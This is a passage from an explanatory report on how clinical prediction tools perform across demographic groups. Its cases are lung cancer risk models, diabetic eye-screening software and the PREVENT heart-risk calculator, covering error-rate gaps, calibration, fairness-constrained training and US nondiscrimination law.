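Sybil's score ranks patients less accurately among men than among women. At the cutoff in the table, its false alarm rate is 10% for both sexes, but it misses 47% of the cancers in men and 34% of those in women. At a lower cutoff that catches 90% of all cancers, it wrongly flags 54% of the men without cancer and 44% of the women without cancer. A separate cutoff for men would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

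PanCan2b also has different error rates for men and women, but the main cause is a fixed amount that its formula adds for being female. This multiplies a woman's predicted odds of cancer by about 1.8 if everything else is the same. The model ranks the sexes about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 for men and 0.78 for women, but it catches 47% of the cancers in women and 33% of those in men, with false alarm rates of 12% and 9%. In this trial, about 10% of the scans from each sex came from people with cancer, so the formula probably overstates women's risk here, understates men's, or both. Changing the fixed amount would remove most of the gap in error rates.

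The differences by age and schooling are mostly in the false alarm rates. At the lower cutoff, Sybil's false alarm rate is 55% for people over 61 and 43% for younger people. It is 64% for people who didn't finish high school and 49% for those who did. Sybil's AUC hardly differs by age, and the small gap by schooling could be due to chance. Lung cancer becomes more common with age, so even a correct score would flag a larger share of the older people who turn out to be well than of the younger ones.

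The nodule model's results for Black participants are harder to classify. The model misses more of their cancers (61%, against 31% for White participants) but raises fewer false alarms (7% against 10%), which suggests its scores for them run too low. Their lower AUC suggests weaker ranking, though a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.14). Either way, the gap in missed cancers is suspicious, because a correct score with one cutoff tends to miss fewer cases in the group with more disease. Cancer was present in about 15% of Black participants' scans and 10% of White participants' scans.

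### Testing other explanations

Gaur and colleagues then checked whether clinical differences between the groups could explain the gaps. For each gap, they found the ten characteristics whose frequency differed most between the two groups, including smoking history, past illnesses, working conditions and features of the scan. They split the scans into two subsets by one characteristic at a time and compared the groups again within each subset. If the gap persisted in either subset, they ruled out that characteristic as an explanation.

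For example, 34% of the men and 13% of the women had worked without a mask in a job that could harm their lungs. Among people who had done such work, Sybil's AUC was 0.79 for both sexes. Among those who had not, it was 0.82 for men and 0.89 for women, so the researchers ruled out this work as the explanation. Only splitting people by height reduced the gap in both halves, to about 4 points. But the taller half had only 10 scans from women with cancer, and height has no strong link with lung cancer. The researchers suspect a shortcut, because an earlier study showed that Sybil's developers could predict a person's sex, height and weight from a scan.

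Some of the other gaps had plausible clinical explanations. Sybil ranked thinner participants slightly less well, but they had more emphysema, and Sybil does worse on people who have it. PanCan2b gave more false alarms among people who didn't finish high school, but the gap shrank when the researchers compared people of similar age or with nodules of similar size.

None of the ten characteristics accounted for the nodule model's racial gap. The oddest result was for high blood pressure. Among participants without it, the model caught 67% of cancers in Black participants and 71% in White participants. Among those with it, the model caught 19% and 65%. The 19% is 3 of 16 scans, so it may be due to chance.

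This method can miss explanations that involve several characteristics at once. It can also make a gap seem to disappear when the halves are too small to show it. The gap between the sexes may not appear in other data. Earlier studies tested Sybil on a different set of scans from the same trial and on scans from two American hospitals, and found no difference in AUC between men and women.

### Misfit, too little data and noise

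A developer who finds that a model ranks one group less well has to decide what to do about it. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a model's errors in each group into three parts that need different remedies.

Suppose a set of patients look identical to a model, and 20% of them have cancer. The best prediction for all of them is "no cancer," which is wrong 20% of the time. This unavoidable error is called noise. Now suppose developers train the same kind of model on many different samples of patients, and 10% of the resulting models predict cancer for this set. The average error is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. The extra 6 points come from having too little data, since models trained on very large samples would agree with one another. Finally, a model might be too simple to tell these patients apart from a much sicker set, and so predict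 cancer for them however much data it has. Its error would be 80%, and the extra 60 points are misfit. (Statisticians call the last two parts variance and bias.)

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts:

gap = (noise₁ − noise₂) + (misfit₁ − misfit₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)

A more flexible model can reduce misfit, and more patients from the group can reduce variance. Only new measurements can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them unless it is given more information or is less accurate than it could be for at least one group.

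To find out which part dominates, developers can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error against the number of patients. This plot is called a learning curve. It usually follows the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of patients, and α, β and δ are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the invented example below, a model has an error rate of 12% in a large group. In a smaller group of 400 patients, its error rate is 20%, which could be the end of either of two very different curves.

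| Patients from the smaller group | Too little data (α = 2, δ = 10%) | Misfit or noise (α = 0.4, δ = 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 22% |
| 200 | 24% | 21% |
| 400 (all available) | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 (projected) | 15% | 19% |
| 10,000 (projected) | 12% | 18% |

β is 0.5 in both columns. In the first case, the developers should recruit more patients from the smaller group. In the second, recruiting 9,600 more would gain them less than 2 points. The curve can't separate misfit from noise, because δ includes both. To check for misfit, the developers can train a more flexible model on the same information. If the error falls, at least some of it was misfit.

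Chen and colleagues tried this on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, using the first 48 hours of clinical notes to predict who would die in the hospital. Error rates differed among five ethnic groups, and White patients did not have the lowest, although they made up 71% of the total. More training data reduced errors in every group and narrowed some of the gaps. The researchers then looked for the kinds of patients with the widest remaining gaps. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, so they suggest first collecting data on more of these patients or taking more measurements from them. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is reasonable for deaths but was not for the cost label in the care management algorithm.

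Comparing the lung cancer models also gives some clues about why a score ranks some groups less well. Noise is unlikely to explain Sybil's weaker ranking of men, because the nodule model has an AUC of 0.89 for men on the same scans, although it relies on people to mark the nodules. PanCan2b has an AUC of 0.81 for heavier participants and 0.73 for thinner ones. The nodule model, which is more flexible and uses more detailed information, has AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88, so it ranks both groups better and nearly closes the gap.

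Gaur and colleagues think the nodule model's racial gap is probably due to too little data. Only 338 of its 10,183 training scans came from Black participants, and 56 of those were from people with cancer. The trial admitted only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, and research suggests that this rule would exclude most Black Americans who get lung cancer. The researchers recommend collecting new screening data with less biased entry rules. In the meantime, they suggest training the model on altered copies of the existing scans from Black participants, but this wouldn't add kinds of cancer that are missing from the 56 scans.

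Too little training data from a group can't fully explain why these models rank that group less well, since Sybil does worse on men, who supplied 59% of its training scans.

*External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk* (2025) tested Sybil on Asian patients. Among people who had smoked little or never, its AUC was 0.89 for cancers already visible on the scan but 0.56 for future cancers, barely better than chance. Sybil learned from heavy smokers, so the cause may be a shortage of training scans from other people. It may also be noise, since a scan taken years before a cancer appears may hold little sign of it in someone whose lungs haven't been damaged by smoking.

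### What 28 cancers can show

The sensitivity of 39% among Black participants means that the nodule model caught 11 of 28 cancer scans. An estimate from so few cases is very uncertain. If a model catches a share s of n cancers, the standard error of s is

√(s × (1 − s) / n)

If the model catches 10 of 25 cancers, its estimated sensitivity is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or 9.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 21% to 59%. Four times as many cancers would halve its width. Narrowing it to 5 points on each side would take about 370 cancers, or roughly 2,500 scans at the cancer rate among Black participants, compared with 188 in the test set.

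Data on only 28 cancers among Black participants are enough to show that a gap in sensitivity exists. If the nodule model's true sensitivity in this group were 69%, as among White participants, the chance of its catching 11 or fewer of the 28 would be about 0.1%. But the sample is too small to pin down the size of the gap, which could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 48 percentage points.

The evidence is weaker than even the 0.1% suggests. Gaur and colleagues compared sensitivity and specificity for seven characteristics, three models and three cutoffs, which makes 126 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about six would look significant even with no real gaps. The simplest correction divides 5% by 126, so a result would need a probability below 0.04%, and the racial gap would not meet that threshold. That correction is too strict here because many of the comparisons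 overlap (for instance, most of the tall people are men). Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, build a correction of this kind into a method that searches patient data for groups a model serves badly. The 28 scans may also come from fewer than 28 people, since many participants had more than one scan in the test set. A model that misses a person's cancer one year may well miss it the next.

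At the 6% risk cutoff, the nodule model caught 75% of the cancers in Black participants and 89% of those in White participants, though the confidence intervals overlap.

The racial gap is not a problem with the nodule model alone. The researchers counted a gap as substantial only if the two groups' confidence intervals did not overlap. By this rule, the nodule model has a racial gap at the stricter cutoff and Sybil does not. But among Black participants, Sybil caught only 12 of the 28 cancers (43%), while the nodule model caught 11 (39%) and PanCan2b, the older formula, caught 10 (36%). Among White participants, the nodule model caught 69%, Sybil 59% and PanCan2b 38%. The nodule model's large advantage over PanCan2b among White participants therefore almost vanishes among Black participants, at least at this cutoff.

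More data would settle the question, and some is now available for Sybil. ILCN (2025), a lung cancer news site, reported a conference presentation in which Sybil performed consistently across all groups in a Chicago screening programme. The University of Illinois Cancer Center's *Promising AI Tool for Lung Cancer* (2025) describes the patients as predominantly Black.

Groups defined by several characteristics contain even fewer patients. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, divided 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes into 32 groups by sex, age and race. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only 6 patients were Hispanic women over 80. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other." Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate a small group's error rate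 partly from related groups, such as other women or other patients over 80. In their tests, this was considerably more accurate than using each group's data alone. The drawback is that the method tends to underestimate the miss rate of a small group when that rate is unusually high.

### Eye screening: little room for a gap

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so the English NHS regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes. Grading the images by hand is slow. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested whether software could clear the low-risk images and leave the rest to human graders. They ran eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London, where 32% of patients were White, 17% Black and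 39% South Asian. One concern was that differences in retinal pigment would affect the software, much as skin pigment affects oximeters.

For the two most serious grades of disease, the systems' sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.8%. Within each system, it usually varied by less than 2 percentage points across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, though the difference reached 7 points for some older patients. For mild disease with damage near the center of the retina, sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% across the systems and differed by up to 16 points between age groups within a single system.

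Severe disease leaves less room for a gap because it looks so different from a healthy eye. The invented blood test shows the effect. Suppose that one group's readings run 0.5 too low, the cutoff is halfway between the averages for sick and well people, and only the distance between those averages changes:

| Distance between sick and well averages | Miss rate, accurate readings | Miss rate, readings 0.5 low | Gap in points |
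|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 |

The same fault causes almost no extra misses when few sick people score near the cutoff. But the low-reading group's miss rate is about twice the other group's in the first row and nearly four times in the last, so one group can still have most of the misses even when the gap is 2 points.

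The eye systems also kept their miss rates low by flagging many people. Their false alarm rates differed widely between groups, and the group with the higher rate varied by system. Among patients who didn't need a referral, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black and 36% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 38% of Black and 54% of White patients. These gaps matter less than missed disease would, because some of these patients had mild disease that the systems are meant to detect, and a false alarm only takes up a grader's time.

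This evidence of equal performance is much stronger than the evidence about Black participants in the lung cancer study. Rudnicka and colleagues chose the number of visits in advance to estimate sensitivity for the most serious disease with nearly equal precision in the three main ethnic groups. That disease was involved in 1,978 visits. One weakness is that only eight of the 25 companies they invited took part, and the others may have expected poor results.

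The oldest patients remain the exception. Cataracts and small pupils can blur the photographs, and human graders also miss more disease in people over 75. In Chen and colleagues' terms this is noise, and the remedy is another measurement. When the researchers also flagged everyone who did poorly on an eye chart, sensitivity for all disease needing referral rose from 84–99% across the eight systems to 87–99%, and the share of visits sent to human graders rose from 23–74% to 35–77%.

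## Heart disease risk scores: making the error rates equal

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and prevent some heart attacks and strokes, but they can also cause harm, including a few extra cases of diabetes. American doctors therefore decide whether to offer them partly by estimating a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Researchers have built versions of these risk scores with nearly equal error rates across groups, which makes it possible to see what gets worse when the rates are equalized, and for whom.

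From 2013 until 2026, doctors used a calculator called the pooled cohort equations, with separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They considered a statin for patients with a risk above 7.5% and, from 2018, a high dose for those above 20%.

The 7.5% cutoff is partly a matter of judgment. The committee that set it compared how many people take statins for each heart attack or stroke prevented with how many take them for each case of diabetes caused. At a risk of 7.5%, statins prevented more heart attacks and strokes than they caused cases of diabetes, at either a moderate or a high dose. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the benefits and harms would balance at a risk of about 2.5% for a moderate dose and 6% for a high one.

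### A hidden change of cutoff

Suppose that among people who score 7.5%, 5% of one group and 10% of another go on to have a heart attack or stroke. A doctor who treats everyone above 7.5% is then using a true-risk cutoff of 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. Patients with a true risk of 8% get the drug in the first group but not in the second. The race-blind diabetes score had this effect on White and Asian patients.

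A Stanford team measured these hidden cutoffs using six long-running American heart studies with 25,619 participants aged 40 to 79. They trained an ordinary model, then recalibrated it separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men. They also trained models to have equal error rates in the four groups. For each model, they estimated the actual risk of patients whose scores were at the written cutoff.

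| | Real cutoff when the written one is 7.5% | Real cutoff when the written one is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

Training the model for equal error rates did narrow the gaps between the four groups. At the 7.5% cutoff, the standard deviation of their false alarm rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor using the model's scores would treat people with a real risk of 5%, and would not give the high dose to people with a real risk of 35%. The 43.6% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 33% to 54%, because the test set had only 2,562 people and few of them scored that high. The model's AUC was 0.822, close to the ordinary model's 0.827, so checking only how well it ranked people would have missed the problem.

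Recalibration, by contrast, brought the real cutoff closer to 7.5% in every group but increased the spread in miss rates from 2.0 to 3.8 points. It also needs plenty of data. At the 20% cutoff, it turned an overestimate of about 3 points for Black men into an underestimate of about 7 points, though that change could be due to chance.

Good calibration overall can hide these differences. A revised version of the pooled cohort equations was almost exactly right at a risk of 7.5% for all groups combined, but the size of its error varied between groups with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

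### Putting both errors on one scale

Net benefit is a way to judge whether a change in error rates leaves patients better off. Among 1,000 people with a risk of exactly 7.5%, 75 will have a heart attack or stroke and 925 will not. A doctor with a 7.5% cutoff is indifferent about treating them, so 925 unnecessary treatments must weigh as much as 75 necessary ones, and each counts for about one-twelfth. For a cutoff t,

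net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, adapted this measure to statins. They estimated from trials that a moderate dose lowers a patient's risk by 27.5% of its starting value, whatever that value is. They assumed that the drug's harms are the same for everyone. At the best cutoff, harm and benefit must be equal, so the harm is equivalent to 27.5% of 7.5%, or about 2 percentage points of risk. A patient with risk p can therefore expect a net gain of

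0.275 × (p − 7.5%)

This is 0.7 points for a patient with a 10% risk and −0.4 points for one with a 6% risk.

To see what equalizing does, take two invented groups of 1,000 people and a score that gives everyone the right risk.

| Ten-year risk | Net gain from a statin, in points | People in the higher-risk group | People in the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 6% | −0.4 | 200 | 300 |
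| 10% | +0.7 | 300 | 200 |
| 20% | +3.4 | 300 | 100 |

The next table compares a single 7.5% cutoff with four ways of narrowing the gaps. Each cell gives the higher-risk group first. Net benefit is the number of heart attacks and strokes prevented per 1,000 people, after subtracting the equivalent harm.

| | Miss rates | False alarm rates | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 7.5% | 15%, 39% | 57%, 28% | 12.4, 4.8 |
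| Lower cutoff for the lower-risk group | 15%, 15% | 57%, 55% | 12.4, 3.7 |
| Higher cutoff for the higher-risk group | 39%, 39% | 31%, 28% | 10.6, 4.8 |
| Scores pulled two-thirds of the way to the average | 4%, 12% | 78%, 58% | 11.6, 3.6 |
| Everyone gets the average score | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 8.5, −2.5 |

### Separate cutoffs

To lower the miss rate in the lower-risk group from 39% to 15%, doctors would have to treat 267 of its 300 people with a 6% risk. All 300 have the same score, so doctors would have to choose the 267 by lottery. Without the drug, about 16 of the 267 would have a heart attack or stroke, and the drug would prevent 4 or 5 of these. But the drug's harm to all 267 would be equivalent to 5.5 heart attacks or strokes, so the group as a whole would be worse off, though a few people in it would gain a great deal. The higher-risk group would get the same care as before.

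The alternative is to raise the higher-risk group's cutoff. Doctors would then refuse the drug to 258 of the 300 people in that group with a 10% risk, all of whom could expect to benefit from it. This would not help anyone in the lower-risk group.

Here, separate cutoffs also bring the false alarm rates close together, because the score separates sick people from well people about equally in both groups. If the score separated the two better in one group, the clinic would also have to ignore the scores of some randomly chosen patients in that group to match both rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method allows for this.

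Different cutoffs are not always a mistake. The separate troponin cutoffs for women and men apply to a blood level, not to a risk.

### Penalties during training

Developers can instead build the correction into the model. Training usually means adjusting a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. Developers who want equal error rates add a second term:

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' scores

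The developers measure the difference between groups separately among people who had a heart attack or stroke and people who did not. The number λ sets how much prediction error they will accept to reduce that difference. Doctors can then apply one written cutoff to everyone, without checking which group a patient belongs to.

A strong penalty tends to bunch the scores together, since the easiest way to make groups' scores alike is to give everyone nearly the same score. In the invented example, the average risk is 8.6%. If training pulls every score two-thirds of the way towards that average, people whose true risk is 6% get a score of 7.7% and cross the cutoff. The gap in miss rates shrinks from 24 points to 8, but only because 500 people in the two groups now get a drug that is likely to do them more harm than good. People whose true risk is 20% get a score of only 12%, so they would miss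 out on the high dose.

If everyone gets the average score, doctors prescribe statins to everybody, so the error rates are equal across groups. But the lower-risk group would be better off if none of its members took statins.

### The test on 5.8 million patients

Pfohl and colleagues tried to make the error rates equal using insurance records for 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. The ten-year rate of heart attack or stroke was 13.6% among Black patients, 11.0% among White, 10.4% among Hispanic and 8.3% among Asian patients. An ordinary model had the highest false alarm rate and lowest miss rate among Black patients, and the reverse among Asian patients, as one would expect from a sound score when the groups' underlying rates differ.

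As Pfohl and colleagues increased the penalty on unequal error rates, the gaps shrank towards zero. With a strong penalty, the scores bunched around the average risk and net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from the hidden change of cutoff, and a smaller part from poorer ranking. They could recover most of the lost net benefit by adjusting the cutoffs for miscalibration, but this made the error rates at least as unequal as in the ordinary model.

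They also tried training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in AUC between groups, and training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it served worst. Some of these methods improved calibration for some groups. But after the researchers adjusted each model's cutoffs for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model trained on everyone.

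The researchers state two conditions for this result. The recorded outcomes must be equally accurate in every group, which was not true of the cost label in the care management algorithm. Clinics must also be free to choose the cutoff, which is realistic for a cheap pill but not for a programme with a fixed number of places.

The data were also incomplete because over 80% of the patients left the insurer, died or started a statin before their ten-year outcome was known. To make up for this, the researchers had to give extra weight to similar patients with complete records. The comparison also depends on 7.5% or 20% being the right cutoff, but a patient who dreads a stroke and doesn't mind taking pills might reasonably choose a lower one.

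### When correction helps

Lett and colleagues reported more encouraging results in a 2025 study of models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted to the hospital. They corrected the models for intersecting groups, such as Black women, instead of for race and sex separately, and this lowered error rates without reducing overall accuracy.

Intersecting groups matter because their errors can cancel out when the groups are combined. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk, but the true risk is 14% for Black women and white men and 6% for white women and Black men. If these four intersecting groups are the same size, the model is calibrated for women, men, Black patients and white patients, but wrong for every intersecting group.

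Lett's and Pfohl's findings can both be right, because the effect of a correction depends on how good the model already was. Suppose the score in the invented example had given everyone in the lower-risk group half their true risk. Doctors would then treat only the 100 people with a 20% risk, who would score 10%. The group's miss rate would be 70%, and its net benefit 3.4. Correcting the scores lowers the miss rate to 39% and raises the net benefit to 4.8, without harming the other group. Lowering the miss rate further, to 15%, reduces the net benefit to 3.7.

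In that example, the correction raises the false alarm rate from 9% to 28% because it only rescales the scores. If a model also leaves out useful information about a group, a better fit can reduce both false alarms and missed cases.

Pfohl and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern. Their ordinary model slightly overestimated risk in every group. A weak penalty on unequal errors happened to offset this, which improved calibration with little or no loss of net benefit. A developer who tested only weak penalties might conclude that equalizing error rates has no downside, and one who tested only strong penalties might conclude that fairness corrections always do harm.

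The two projects also predicted different outcomes. A heart attack is a medical event, but hospital admission is partly a doctor's decision, so a model that predicts admissions more accurately for some group may also be reproducing how doctors have treated that group. Unchanged overall accuracy doesn't show that every group gained.

### A calculator without race

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which leave out race and add kidney function. The review *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that the data behind them covered 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

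The 2026 American cholesterol guideline replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT and lowered the cutoffs. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should now recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and a high-dose statin from 10%. Treatment is reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. Adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% may also get a statin if their cholesterol is fairly high or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

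PREVENT's estimates run about 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator's, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), so these cutoffs are less strict than they look beside the old ones. A person who scored 7.5% on the old calculator would typically score about 4% on PREVENT, and would no longer reach the level at which doctors should recommend treatment.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the combined effect from national survey data. Switching calculators while keeping the 7.5% cutoff would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group taking statins or recommended to take them. Lowering the cutoff to 5% put 7.4 million back. The net loss of 3.0 million fell unevenly:

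| | Change at the 5% cutoff, in points | Change if the optional criteria also count, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White adults | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian adults | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |

The optional criteria add 20.8 million people overall, mostly because of the 30-year rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) gives a higher estimate of nearly 25 million.

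Diao and colleagues attribute the larger drop among Black adults to the removal of race, because the old equations gave Black patients a higher starting risk. They worry that gaps in treatment may widen, since Black Americans die of heart disease at higher rates and already receive recommended statins less often. But if the old equations overestimated Black patients' risk, some of those who lost a recommendation didn't need statins. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how well PREVENT is calibrated.

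### Is PREVENT calibrated in every group?

The best evidence for PREVENT comes from a cohort of more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the old equations on 298,276 of these patients. The old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was close to correct in all of them. The two ranked patients about equally well, so the improvement was almost entirely in calibration.

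Results elsewhere are less reassuring. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of a Californian health plan for up to ten years. They divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a ratio above 1 means the score is too high. For heart attack and stroke, the ratio was 1.27 among Asian adults as a whole. Dividing the guideline's 5% cutoff by the ratio gives a rough idea of the real cutoff in each group:

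| | Predicted risk ÷ observed risk | What a 5% cutoff amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adults | 1.50 | 3.3% |
| Chinese adults | 1.49 | 3.4% |
| Japanese adults | 1.36 | 3.7% |
| Vietnamese adults | 1.30 | 3.8% |
| Filipino adults | 1.13 | 4.4% |

This assumes that the average error also holds at the cutoff, which may not be true. For all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, the ratio was 1.18 among Asian adults and 0.84 among White adults, so a single cutoff would be looser for Asian patients and stricter for White patients.

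Statins complicate these comparisons because a correct 8% score will look too high if some patients start a statin and avoid a heart attack as a result. But 29% of the Asian adults and 28% of the White adults were taking statins at the start, so treatment probably doesn't explain most of the gap, unless many more people in one group started taking them later.

Adding more information did not help everyone either. A fuller version of PREVENT also uses blood sugar, a urine test and how deprived the patient's neighborhood is. For all cardiovascular disease, this version moved the ratio to 0.96 among Asian adults, which is almost exactly right, but lowered it further among White adults, to 0.63. Au and colleagues note that many patients had no result for the extra tests, which may be part of the reason.

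I.M. Matters' *PREVENT equations appear superior for predicting short-term CVD risk in young adults* (2025) found that, among young adults in a Kaiser health plan, PREVENT predicted about half the heart attacks and strokes that Black patients went on to have (a ratio of 0.54). So few people have a heart attack or stroke at that age that correcting the scores would rarely lift a patient above a 3% risk. The 30-year estimates matter more, since they now make many younger adults eligible. The ratio for 30-year risk was 0.63, so patients scored at the guideline's 10% cutoff would have an actual risk of about 16%. But anyone followed for 30 years joined a study decades ago, and today's young adults may face a different risk.

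Calibration also varies between health systems. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in three of four American health systems and came close in the fourth. The underestimate was larger for women in two systems and for men in another, so no single adjustment for sex could correct all of them. A health system could correct the error by recalibrating the score on its own patients, if it had enough of them.

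When the score leaves a decision uncertain, the 2026 guideline suggests a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries.

### What American law asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued in May 2024 applies the ban to tools that help doctors make decisions about patients. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include paper flowcharts as well as software. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools they use take any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that each one leads to discrimination. They are responsible even if another company made the tool.

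In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A government notice in June (Federal Register, 2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force, including the one on decision tools. How strictly the government will enforce it is unclear. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* mentions changing priorities, a reorganized health department and the removal of several online compliance resources. Patients can also sue under Section 1557.

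The rule doesn't define discrimination by any particular error rate. Chouldechova showed that when disease rates differ between groups, a tool will generally have a gap between them in either its error rates or its positive predictive value. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) points out that a patient could plausibly call either gap unfair, so developers may fear that any design will break the rule.

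La Cava and colleagues advise choosing the measure based on what the tool is for. If missing a case does more harm than a false alarm, they would prioritize low miss rates in every group, even if some groups then have more false alarms. Pfohl and colleagues argue instead that the cutoff should already reflect that harm. Using a 7.5% cutoff means treating a missed heart attack as about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. If that ratio is too low, the remedy consistent with their approach is to lower the cutoff for everyone. La Cava and colleagues' advice makes more sense when a group's risk scores are unreliable, because the cutoff then doesn't correspond to the intended level of risk.

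They also criticize the rule because it requires regular checks only of tools that use a protected characteristic, so a chest X-ray model that receives only the image could escape review. The extra work might also lead hospitals to avoid tools that predict more accurately by using race or sex. The government estimated that a hospital could review all its tools in an hour, but a review of one two-variable formula for kidney function took ten months.

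PREVENT uses age and sex, so hospitals have to review it. Comparing miss rates by age would show that it misses most heart attacks in people in their thirties, but that would be true even if every score were accurate, because very few people that age score above 3%. It would be more useful to compare observed risks among patients who score 3%, 5% and 10%, to see whether each cutoff corresponds to the same risk in women and men, and in younger and older patients.
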